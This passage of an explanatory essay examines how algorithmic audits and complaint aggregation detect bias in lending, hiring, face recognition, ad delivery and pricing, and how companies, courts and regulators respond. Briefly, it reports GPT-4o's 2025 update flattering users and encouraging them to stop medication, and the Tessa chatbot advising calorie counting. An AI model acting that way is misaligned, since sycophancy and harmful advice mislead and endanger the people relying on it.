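The mortgage trial is closer to an audit of an algorithm, and it ran into more problems. The Markup had found racial disparities in loan approvals that remained after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed the problem. They used records of 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if the lender refused them a loan even though their debts were low relative to their income. They aimed to flag any group harmed at least 1.2 times as often as average.

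Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful pattern, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In another, every refused applicant complained. In the least helpful, the people in the worst financial position complained most. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, with the true average relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

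| β | Healthy finances report most | Every refused applicant reports | Worst finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups the test flagged had, on average, suffered much more than their share of unjustified refusals, even when many complaints came from people the lender had reason to refuse. But a modest increase in β made the test many times slower. With β at 1.8 and the most helpful reporting, one of the 100 runs produced no alarm within 40,000 reports. A stricter test that only counts reports produced no alarm in any of its 100 runs.

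A faster but only approximately valid version of the counting test made a different mistake, flagging groups that were over-represented among the complaints but hardly worse off than anyone else. With β at 1.6 and the least helpful reporting, it flagged groups after an average of 271 reports, and their average relative risk was 1.05.

The betting test did better than its guarantee. Under the least helpful reporting pattern, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as average. Putting b = 2.7 and β = 1.8 into the formula gives a relative risk of at least 0.67, which is below 1 and so doesn't guarantee that a group faces above-average risk. The test still found badly treated groups, but another lender's applicants might behave differently, and a real administrator wouldn't know b.

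The simulated applicants were also very willing to complain. If only one in 100 refused applicants reported, regardless of their finances, collecting 519 reports would take about 52,000 refusals. A large lender might reach that number. A typical pymetrics position has about 1,000 rejected applicants, who would file about ten reports. The database's administrator could therefore test the vendor as a whole long before testing any single job, but pooled results can hide the jobs with the worst disparities. The administrator can define groups by job as well as by race, but each group will then have very few reports.

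### Who complains and who stays silent

People can contribute reports without knowing that a system discriminated against them. A woman refused by a bank can report the refusal, her age and her race, and the test makes the comparison. But she has to know that somebody made a decision about her and where to report it. Prisoners in Catalonia who had never heard of RisCanvi could not have complained about their scores. The test also detects only differences between groups, so it would miss a pay cut that affects every driver equally.

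Groups that under-report are harder to protect. The assumption about b limits how much more readily than average a group complains, but sets no lower limit. A group that suffers harm at 1.5 times the average rate but reports only 0.6 times as readily as average sends 0.9 times its expected share of reports, and the test will probably never flag it. People who depend on a system for parole or work have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a system is safe.

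In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), a follow-up to the statistical paper, Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that people may find reporting too burdensome or not know that they can do it. They suggest that administrators verify some reports or use outside information to work out who is reporting. They also point to statistical methods for estimating and correcting for uneven reporting rates. These methods may reduce the problem, but they need data that a new database won't have at first.

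False reports could also mislead the test by inflating a group's share of complaints. Suppose a database holds 1,000 honest reports, and a group that makes up 10% of applicants has sent 100 of them. Another 91 invented reports would raise its share to 17.5%. A company could also hide a real disparity by inventing reports from people outside the group. Dai and colleagues call such gaming a serious concern, and mention the online crowds that flood a product with hostile reviews. They reply that people's behavior can only be learned from a working system, and that its designers should think carefully about incentives.

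That is a reasonable answer for researchers, but a campaign group about to accuse a bank needs more. It could ask for proof of each application, such as a reference number, though this would put off people who fear retaliation. Checking identities also doesn't account for the effect of publicity. A news story about bias against one group may prompt more of its members to report, which raises b without anybody lying.

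The administrator may not know the reference population either. If the group in the earlier example is actually 15% of applicants, its 17.5% of reports is only 1.17 times its share, and the guaranteed relative risk falls from 1.4 to 0.93. Dai and colleagues reply that administrators can estimate these shares with standard techniques, and that sequential tests can handle shares that change over time. These methods help when figures are imprecise, but not when a company refuses to say who applied or when applicants' race was never recorded, as with most pymetrics applicants. Applicant totals by group are less than most auditors ask for, since a lender or vendor could publish them without revealing how it treats anyone, but outsiders still need someone to provide them.

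### Where people can report AI harms now

Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They set three conditions for one: the people affected report their own experiences of a particular AI system, someone combines the reports over time to evaluate that AI system, and certain results lead to action.

Social media can meet these conditions by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts helped by showing how many people shared the problem. But these examples were often funny or shocking, and the fault seemed to affect everyone. A fault that harms a small group in less striking ways would attract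 much less attention.

Posts can also reveal slower changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that an observer could have spotted this almost as it happened. Without records of actual use, though, posts can't show how common the behaviour is.

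Public incident databases gather news about any AI system rather than reports about a particular one. Examples are the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One entry, about police in New Orleans who used banned face-recognition software, describes the department's conduct but gives very little information about how often the software fails. Entries about different products can't be combined into a rate of harm for any of them. Such databases also often rely on second-hand reports, according to Ojewale and colleagues. Bug bounties do concern a particular system, but companies typically use them to fix one flaw at a time.

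The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects data closer to what is needed. It forwards complaints from the public to the banks concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from these findings. They blame the emphasis on resolving each complaint separately. VAERS staff, by contrast, continually look for patterns across reports.

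One hospital system has begun to collect clinicians' reports of mistakes made by an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments. A preliminary analysis of a batch of reports found types of error that could affect patients' safety. But the analysis was retrospective, so it didn't test whether reports could give early warning as they came in.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets individuals and organisations report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the Commission's AI Office. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the tool covers, with some exceptions, AI that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Complaints about other systems, including most hiring software, go to national authorities.

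Many EU countries were slow to appoint supervisory authorities for AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reports that Denmark still had no supervisory authority in August, when rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

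Even a working complaints office might not notice a pattern. Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, doesn't require authorities to count complaints by group or compare complainants with a system's users. PPC Land reports that the AI Office's form requires the complainant's identity, the country and a detailed description of the breach. To make that comparison, the office would also need each complainant's age, sex or ethnic origin, and the make-up of the population the system affects. Having to give a name may also discourage the people with the most to lose from complaining. The European Commission's *AI Act whistleblower tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the companies concerned.

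Outside organisations could do the analysis themselves, if they can pay for it. Dai and colleagues warn that such projects often depend on foundation grants and may not last. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, has disappeared. FairFare, which collects drivers' records to estimate what ride-hailing companies pay, has survived in a new form, and its figures have influenced legislation.

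A union or patients' association could also avoid an unknown reference population by accepting reports only from its members, whose age and sex it may already know. The result would apply only to those members. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that public interest organisations can also use the EU complaints tool, so an association could send the AI Office a pattern it had already tested, rather than rely on officials to find it among separate complaints.

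## What do companies and agencies change after an audit?

Auditors who find a pattern of harm usually cannot stop it themselves and need someone else to act. Publicity can embarrass a company, and customers can threaten to leave. Regulators can investigate, courts can order or approve a remedy, and legislators can ban a practice for everyone. Some companies cooperate without much pressure. The developer of the health-cost algorithm, for example, worked on a fairer version with the researchers who had found the fault.

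### What would show that an audit caused a change?

A company that changes a system after an audit may have already planned the change, or may be reacting to a lawsuit or a protest. Looking only at successes doesn't establish whether the audit caused the change. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), for example, analysed 40 campaigns that ended with an organisation abandoning an algorithm, so it can't show how many similar campaigns failed.

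The best evidence would come from testing companies the auditors named and companies they didn't, before and after publication. Suppose a named company's error rate falls from 30% to 10% while an unnamed company's falls from 30% to 25%. The estimated effect of naming is (30 − 10) − (30 − 25) = 15 percentage points, assuming both companies would have improved at the same pace if neither had been named.

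Auditors rarely have all four measurements. They can still check how soon the company acted, whether it changed what they had measured, and what its staff wrote to each other at the time. Such emails seldom become public except in court, however. Public statements are weaker evidence, because companies often prefer to credit a change to their customers or their own values rather than to a critic.

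### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave them many more darker-skinned faces than the usual test sets had. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

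In December 2017 the auditors sent the three companies a draft that didn't name them, then named them in the version published two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product got wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
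|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors sent the draft, and the other two companies took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The companies hadn't received the test photographs, so they couldn't simply have trained their software on them. The audit therefore probably hastened the repairs. How much it helped is harder to measure because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too, from a worse start.

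The follow-up also shows why auditors should repeat a test themselves. When IBM ran its own version of the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors found. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The repairs were narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task auditors had publicly tested, and suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the failures the public has seen. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a larger test of 189 algorithms from across the industry. In checks of whether two photographs showed the same person, the software wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. Police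 face searches are closer to this task than to guessing gender.

### Does a more accurate product mean more surveillance?

Face recognition that works equally well on everyone may be worse for people whom the police already watch too closely. The process of fixing the software can also do harm. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to address the shortcomings that *Gender Shades* had exposed, using pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people in them had not agreed to let their photos be used to train face recognition.

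The auditors accept that face analysis can be abused even when it is accurate, and they want limits on its use as well as lower error rates. They say their figures have helped opponents of the technology. Shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville banned their own agencies from using face recognition.

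In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year and later extended the suspension, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd were the immediate cause. Amazon had known about its software's error rates for more than a year and had disputed the auditors' methods, so the figures alone hadn't led it to stop sales. But the protesters might well have focused their demands on other police equipment if nobody had shown that this software made more mistakes with Black faces.

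These decisions were voluntary, and police forces could still buy from other suppliers. Detroit's police changed their rules only after a lawsuit over the 2020 arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom face recognition software had wrongly matched to a picture of a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, they may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition match alone. That rule would still be useful if the software became more accurate, because it concerns what officers do with a match.

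### Thirteen days at Instacart

The grocery delivery company Instacart reacted much faster to an audit of its prices. For its report *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union to recruit 437 volunteers in September 2025. In each of five tests, the volunteers filled their online carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop at the same time. They chose in-store collection to rule out delivery costs, and sent in screenshots. After discarding incomplete or mistaken entries, the researchers had 193 left.

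About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average, which the researchers calculated as $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is closer to a worst case than a typical loss, because a family would pay that much extra only if it was repeatedly among the shoppers charged the most, and Instacart says it assigns shoppers to price groups at random, by product category and location.

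The researchers also checked whether age, race, sex, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found no meaningful link. Each test had so few shoppers that they could have missed a small one. They had strong evidence that people saw different prices but only weak evidence of why.

An audit of Instacart's price tests was published on 9 December. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* says that over the next two weeks at least 12 members of Congress wrote to the company or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. On 22 December, Instacart ended retailers' price tests on its platform, saying that they had "missed the mark for some customers". It continued to let shops and food brands test discounts on different shoppers.

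This is about as clear a case of cause and effect as a single audit can offer, because Instacart stopped the practice the volunteers had documented, acknowledged the concern about it, and had no other obvious reason to stop. Instacart agreed that same month to refund $60 million to customers, but that settled an unrelated case about delivery fees and subscriptions. The company also disputed how the auditors described its practices. Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025) quotes Instacart's complaint that the report had confused ordinary price tests with dynamic pricing and "surveillance pricing", which means using a customer's personal data to set a price.

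It was easier for Instacart to give way quickly than it would be for a parole system. By its own account, only ten retailers were running the tests, and shoppers who felt cheated could go to the shop instead, whereas prisoners can't switch to a different parole system.

Regulators have acted more slowly. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart how it was complying with a state law that requires companies to disclose pricing based on personal data. The House Oversight Committee (2026) questioned Instacart and Uber in March, and in August the FTC proposed an enforcement policy on personalised pricing. In October the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. The orders are part of a general market study, and the FTC has made no finding against any of the nine companies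 (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

New laws have gone further, but they address a slightly different practice. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* lists Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle as places that had outlawed surveillance pricing by November 2026. These laws can't be attributed to the Instacart test alone, because Consumer Reports had also published other pricing investigations and helped legislators in more than ten states and cities. The test also didn't find surveillance pricing, and a ban on using personal data to set prices wouldn't, by itself, stop a company from charging shoppers different prices at random.

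### Facebook's housing and job advertisements

Facebook changed how it distributes advertisements only after several rounds of audits and lawsuits. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook that excluded people whom the site classified as having an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook promised to prevent this, but a year later it accepted rental advertisements from ProPublica that excluded African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, among others. In March 2019, to settle lawsuits by civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit offers by age, sex or postcode.

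That removed the advertisers' choices, but Facebook's software still decides which members of an eligible audience see an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in 2019 that this step could discriminate by itself. They bought job advertisements with identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

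To test whether users' reactions explained the difference, the researchers made pictures so transparent that people saw only a blank space, though software could still read them. Facebook still sent stereotypically male pictures mostly to men, so the skew came from the software's predictions about the picture.

In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why Facebook showed some job advertisements more to men and others more to women. They paired jobs that needed similar qualifications, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Domino's had more male drivers and Instacart had more female ones. Facebook showed each advertisement disproportionately to the sex that already dominated the job, but LinkedIn did not.

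The US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled the same day in June 2022. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and the people who had missed the advertisements got nothing. Meta also agreed to build a system, under court oversight, to correct who was shown the advertisements, and introduced this Variance Reduction System in January 2023. After enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares the makeup of that audience with that of everyone who was eligible to see it, then adjusts Meta's bids for advertising space to reduce the difference. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and places of residence, and adds random noise to protect privacy.

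By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance between a group's share of an advertisement's eligible audience and its share of the views to 10 percentage points or less for 91.7% of the larger housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by estimated race. For example, if women make up 50% of the eligible audience but account for 65% of the views, the variance is 15 points.

In 2025 Imana, Zeyu Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside, using only the tools available to any advertiser. The system reduced the variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this because compliance is measured in views, and showing an advertisement to one woman ten times adds as many views as showing it to ten women. The terms also let Meta reduce a gap by showing the advertisement less to the favoured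 group, without showing it to anyone new. The researchers tried a simpler method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the settlement's aims didn't require reaching fewer people.

Meta said it would extend the correction to job and credit advertisements, but the correction did not cover other kinds. In a 2024 test, Imana and colleagues found that Meta showed advertisements for for-profit colleges to proportionally more Black users than comparable advertisements for public universities. Similarly, after *Gender Shades*, companies improved most on the tasks that auditors had tested.

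### What courts can do with evidence of unequal outcomes

In American courts, audits are most useful in disparate-impact cases. In an employment case, the claimant must first show that a specific practice causes worse outcomes for a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well. An impact ratio helps with the first step, and a test of alternative models could help with the last. The court can award back pay and order the employer to change the practice, but damages for distress require proof of intent, which an external audit can seldom provide.

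Housing law allows similar claims. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a government voucher that would cover part of her rent. SafeRent, a company that scores tenants for landlords, gave her 324 points when the landlord wanted 443. She and other tenants sued. They argued that the score counted credit history, on which Black and Hispanic applicants do worse on average, but not the voucher that made the rent affordable.

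In November 2024 a court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, which included compensation for the tenants. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and because it settled, no trial tested the tenants' statistics. For five years, the company may not score applicants with vouchers anywhere in the country unless an independent organisation has validated the score for fairness.

*Mobley v. Workday* could provide that test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none, sometimes being rejected within hours. He sued in 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40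 to join a collective action about age, and more than 15,000 have joined.

In September 2026 the claimants asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability as well. Workday opposed this in November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports its arguments, which closely match the weaknesses of an audit done with incomplete records. The claimants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contained no ages, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It points out that applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

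That last comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or get a rejection. The two sets of employers could produce similar reports even if the software were biased. A sound comparison would need selection rates by age at both sets of employers. But the claimants have to prove that the software did harm, and so far they don't seem to have been able to do that with Workday's records.

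The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. At the earlier stage, she reasoned that differences between employers don't defeat the case if a single policy exists and statistics can prove its net effect, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. But a net effect is a pooled result, so, as at pymetrics, it could pass the four-fifths rule even if the worst disparities were in particular jobs, which are harder to litigate together.

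The age claims face a further risk because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. Workday can still raise the point at the end of the case.

### Fewer federal cases, more state and private ones

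This kind of evidence still has value despite President Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact liability. Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991, the Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But the order told federal agencies to stop using the theory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing its guidance on how to assess AI for adverse impact. The agency has since deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In September 2025 it also began closing workers' complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

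The most serious loss for auditors may be access to employers' records. The EEOC can demand those records while it investigates a complaint, which an academic can't do. If the agency closes the complaint, the worker may still sue, but has to find lawyers and experts willing to work for years before seeing the data. A finding that would once have prompted a federal investigation now needs a private claimant or a state official to take it up. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, written by lawyers who represent employers, predicted this shift in 2025.

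Several states have given such findings more weight. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have treated bias testing, or its absence, as relevant evidence in discrimination cases about automated tools, so an employer there could find it harder to explain ignoring an outside audit. Since 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In 2025, Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from the student lender Earnest, which the state's attorney general had accused of using an AI model with a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. A company that operates nationwide may therefore have to take an impact ratio seriously whatever federal policy is, but workers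 in other states have less protection.

European law calls the same idea indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove it didn't discriminate. This helps outside auditors, who can often show a disparity but not explain it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a court may consider the employer's refusal to give any information.

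The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook in several European countries and found that the platform showed some of them overwhelmingly to one sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither body can force Meta to comply. Their decisions could help someone who sues, but they are weaker remedies than the American settlement, which set numerical targets that a court could enforce.

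### Do audits legitimise systems that should not exist?

An audit of how well a system works can leave the impression that the system should be in use. HireVue's case suggests this worry is justified, since the audit it commissioned did not cover its most disputed feature, the analysis of applicants' faces. A privacy group complained to the FTC, and critics attacked the idea of judging people by their expressions. The company then dropped the feature in January 2021, saying it added little to the predictions. The critics who rejected the feature outright probably did more for applicants than the auditors did, though HireVue publicised its favourable audit when it dropped the feature.

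The history of face recognition suggests that an audit can do more than legitimise a technology. Better error rates did not end the dispute that followed *Gender Shades*. Campaigners used the old rates to demand bans, and companies stopped selling to police after they had improved their products. An audit can support abolition when a system's owner has defended it as accurate or neutral, because the results undermine that defence. It helps much less when the owner's accuracy claims are true and people object to being watched at all.

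Critics have a stronger case when they say that audits favour harms that are easy to count. The Meta settlement measured fair access to housing as a percentage of views, so the company could meet the target even if fewer people saw the advertisements. Price differences are even easier to count. In the Seattle test, Instacart's most expensive basket cost only about $10 more than its cheapest, but anyone could understand the volunteers' screenshots, and the company acted within two weeks. The harm done by the arrest advertisements that Sweeney studied is harder to express in money. Courts and newspapers also want figures, so audits aren't the only cause of this preference, but auditors will reinforce it if they choose targets for their chances of success.

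*Saving Face* argues that auditors should examine the procedures behind a system as well as its outcomes. For face recognition, that would include where the training pictures came from. The error rates in *Gender Shades* couldn't show this, and IBM's use of Flickr photographs made it an urgent question. Auditors can also compare a system with having no system, instead of only checking whether it is less biased than the year before. Before they publish, they can state what a good result wouldn't justify. An audit of police face recognition could say, for example, that equal error rates don't justify filming a demonstration.

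## Do audits come early enough to stop a harm becoming entrenched?

Auditors can recommend that an institution switch a system off, but the institution can do so only if it has another way to do the work. It usually has one when the system is new. A few years later, the people who used to make the decisions may have left and other departments may rely on the system's output, so an audit can correctly identify a harm but come too late to stop it.

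### How a system becomes hard to remove

Arkansas used to have human assessors decide how much home care to give disabled residents on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It then switched to an algorithm called RUGS, which severely cut most residents' hours. *The Fall of an Algorithm*, by Nari Johnson and colleagues, describes how officials scrambled to set up a new process after a court ruled against the algorithm. A chatbot that no other process depends on is much easier to drop than an algorithm used to allocate care.

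Contracts can also determine when an agency stops using a system. In 2011, the Los Angeles police began using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. About nine years later, they chose not to renew the contract.

An old system's mistakes can carry over to a new one through the records of past decisions. Suppose a welfare agency has 1,000 claimants in each of two districts, and 5% of the claims in each are wrong. Its software sends investigators to 400 claimants in the first district and 100 in the second. They find 20 wrong claims in the first and five in the second. If the agency trains a new model on these records and treats every unchecked claim as correct, claimants in the first district will look four times as risky as those in the second. Scrapping the old software doesn't solve this, because the records still reflect its uneven checks.

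When one customer drops a system, the vendor can go on selling it to others. Palo Alto ended its contract with PredPol, but records requests revealed that dozens of other American cities still had contracts with the company. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's technology in 2023. Similarly, when one employer gives up a shared hiring model, the model stays in use at every other employer that has it.

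Many customers may already depend on a product by the time outsiders test it. The health software company Epic launched a model in 2017 to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent tests from 2021 onwards found that it was less accurate than reported and raised many false alarms. Several hundred American hospitals had the model, and Epic overhauled it instead of withdrawing it.

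Some effects remain even after an institution removes a system completely. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation dropped an algorithm it had already used, it did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions. As far as they could tell, rejected CVs stayed rejected and closed child-welfare investigations stayed closed.

### What happened in 40 campaigns

Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns, successful or not, that tried to make an organisation abandon an algorithm. They started with cases they knew from research, read every incident posted before 2024 in three databases of AI harms, and consulted activists and academics. They also searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then chose 40 cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct the events. They stopped adding cases when further ones raised no new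 themes.

The researchers divide a campaign into six phases. During discovery, people learn that a system exists or does harm. Critics investigate it (diagnosis), publicise their findings (dissemination) and argue with its owner (dialogue). The owner or an authority then decides whether to repair or abandon the system (decision). In the final phase, death, the owner winds the system down and people seek redress. Campaigns can skip or repeat phases. External audits belong mainly to diagnosis, so they can't begin until an outsider knows about the system.

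By the time of the study, 24 of the 40 systems had been abandoned, most by their owners' choice. Every case that depended on a court or a government agency enforcing the law took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they secured a settlement over cuts to home care.

These figures don't mean a campaign has a 60% chance of success. The researchers needed well-documented cases, so they had to leave out systems that nobody noticed and complaints that no journalist reported. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, which is why PredPol is among the 24.

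The study's findings on speed also need careful interpretation. Owners responded faster to criticism that spread widely, but harms that are easy to publicise may also be easier to fix. Court cases may be slow partly because people sue the owners who refuse to give way. An average of only the 24 abandoned systems would understate how long campaigns take, because it would leave out the 16 systems still in use.

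### Stopped before use, after days or after years

The cases vary widely in how long a system ran before outsiders challenged it, and in how long it survived afterwards.

| System | In use before the challenge | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a Brooklyn housing complex | Not installed | The landlord dropped the plan |
| Missouri's home-care algorithm | Not in use | The state dropped it after outsiders tested it |
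| Tessa, a chatbot about eating disorders | 15 months | Its owner announced its closure two days after a user posted harmful answers |
| Oregon's child-welfare tool | Four years | The state decided to stop within two weeks of a news story |
| Pittsburgh's predictive policing | 20 months | The city said 20 months later that the trial had ended |
| Arkansas's home-care algorithm | Residents objected when it cut their hours | The state abandoned it about three years later |
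| Jordan's system for allocating cash aid | 29 months before investigators began interviews | Still in use when the study appeared |

The Brooklyn tenants acted earliest. Their landlord wanted to use face recognition to control entry to Atlantic Plaza Towers, and they resisted with help from a legal group and protested outside the building. The system wasn't running, so they had no error rates from the building to cite, but they didn't need any because they objected to having the system at all. A campaign like this can prevent entrenchment completely, but only if residents hear about the plan in time.

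Missouri's case is better evidence for early audits. The state published its proposed algorithm for deciding who qualified for home care and invited comments. Legal aid groups and outside researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients. The results showed that many people would lose care, and the researchers found logical errors in the algorithm. The state abandoned the algorithm before anyone lost care because of it.

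The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, switched off its chatbot Tessa within days of users' complaints, but that didn't bring back its helpline. NEDA had launched Tessa in February 2022. In May 2023 news came out that it had dismissed its helpline staff after they voted to unionise, and that it intended to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa advising her to count calories and lose weight, which can trigger an eating disorder. A NEDA vice-president accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation.

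Oregon reacted almost as fast, but much later in the system's life. The state used a tool to help screen reports of child maltreatment. After the Associated Press reported that such tools could worsen racial disparities, Senator Ron Wyden contacted the department, which soon decided to stop using it. By then, families had been subject to the tool for four years. The quick decision suggests that Oregon could have managed without it earlier if someone had raised the problem.

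In Arkansas and Idaho, people knew immediately that they had lost care. They still needed lawyers to force the states to act, and the cuts could do serious harm until a court intervened. Earlier discovery would have made little difference there, because people had no quick way to stop the cuts.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam looked for harm in its Smart Check model before coming to rely on it. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, it used 15 pieces of data and was trained on historical records. An employee checked the applications it flagged.

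The city began the project in 2021, found bias when it tested the model, and revised it. It then piloted the new version on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

Tests on old records had therefore not been enough, even though the city knew what kind of problem to look for. The pilot caught what those tests missed, but it did some harm to the real applicants in it. The city had also said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether this way of working was better for residents, so stopping was a normal outcome. An agency that has already dismissed its investigators can't treat stopping as a normal outcome of a pilot.

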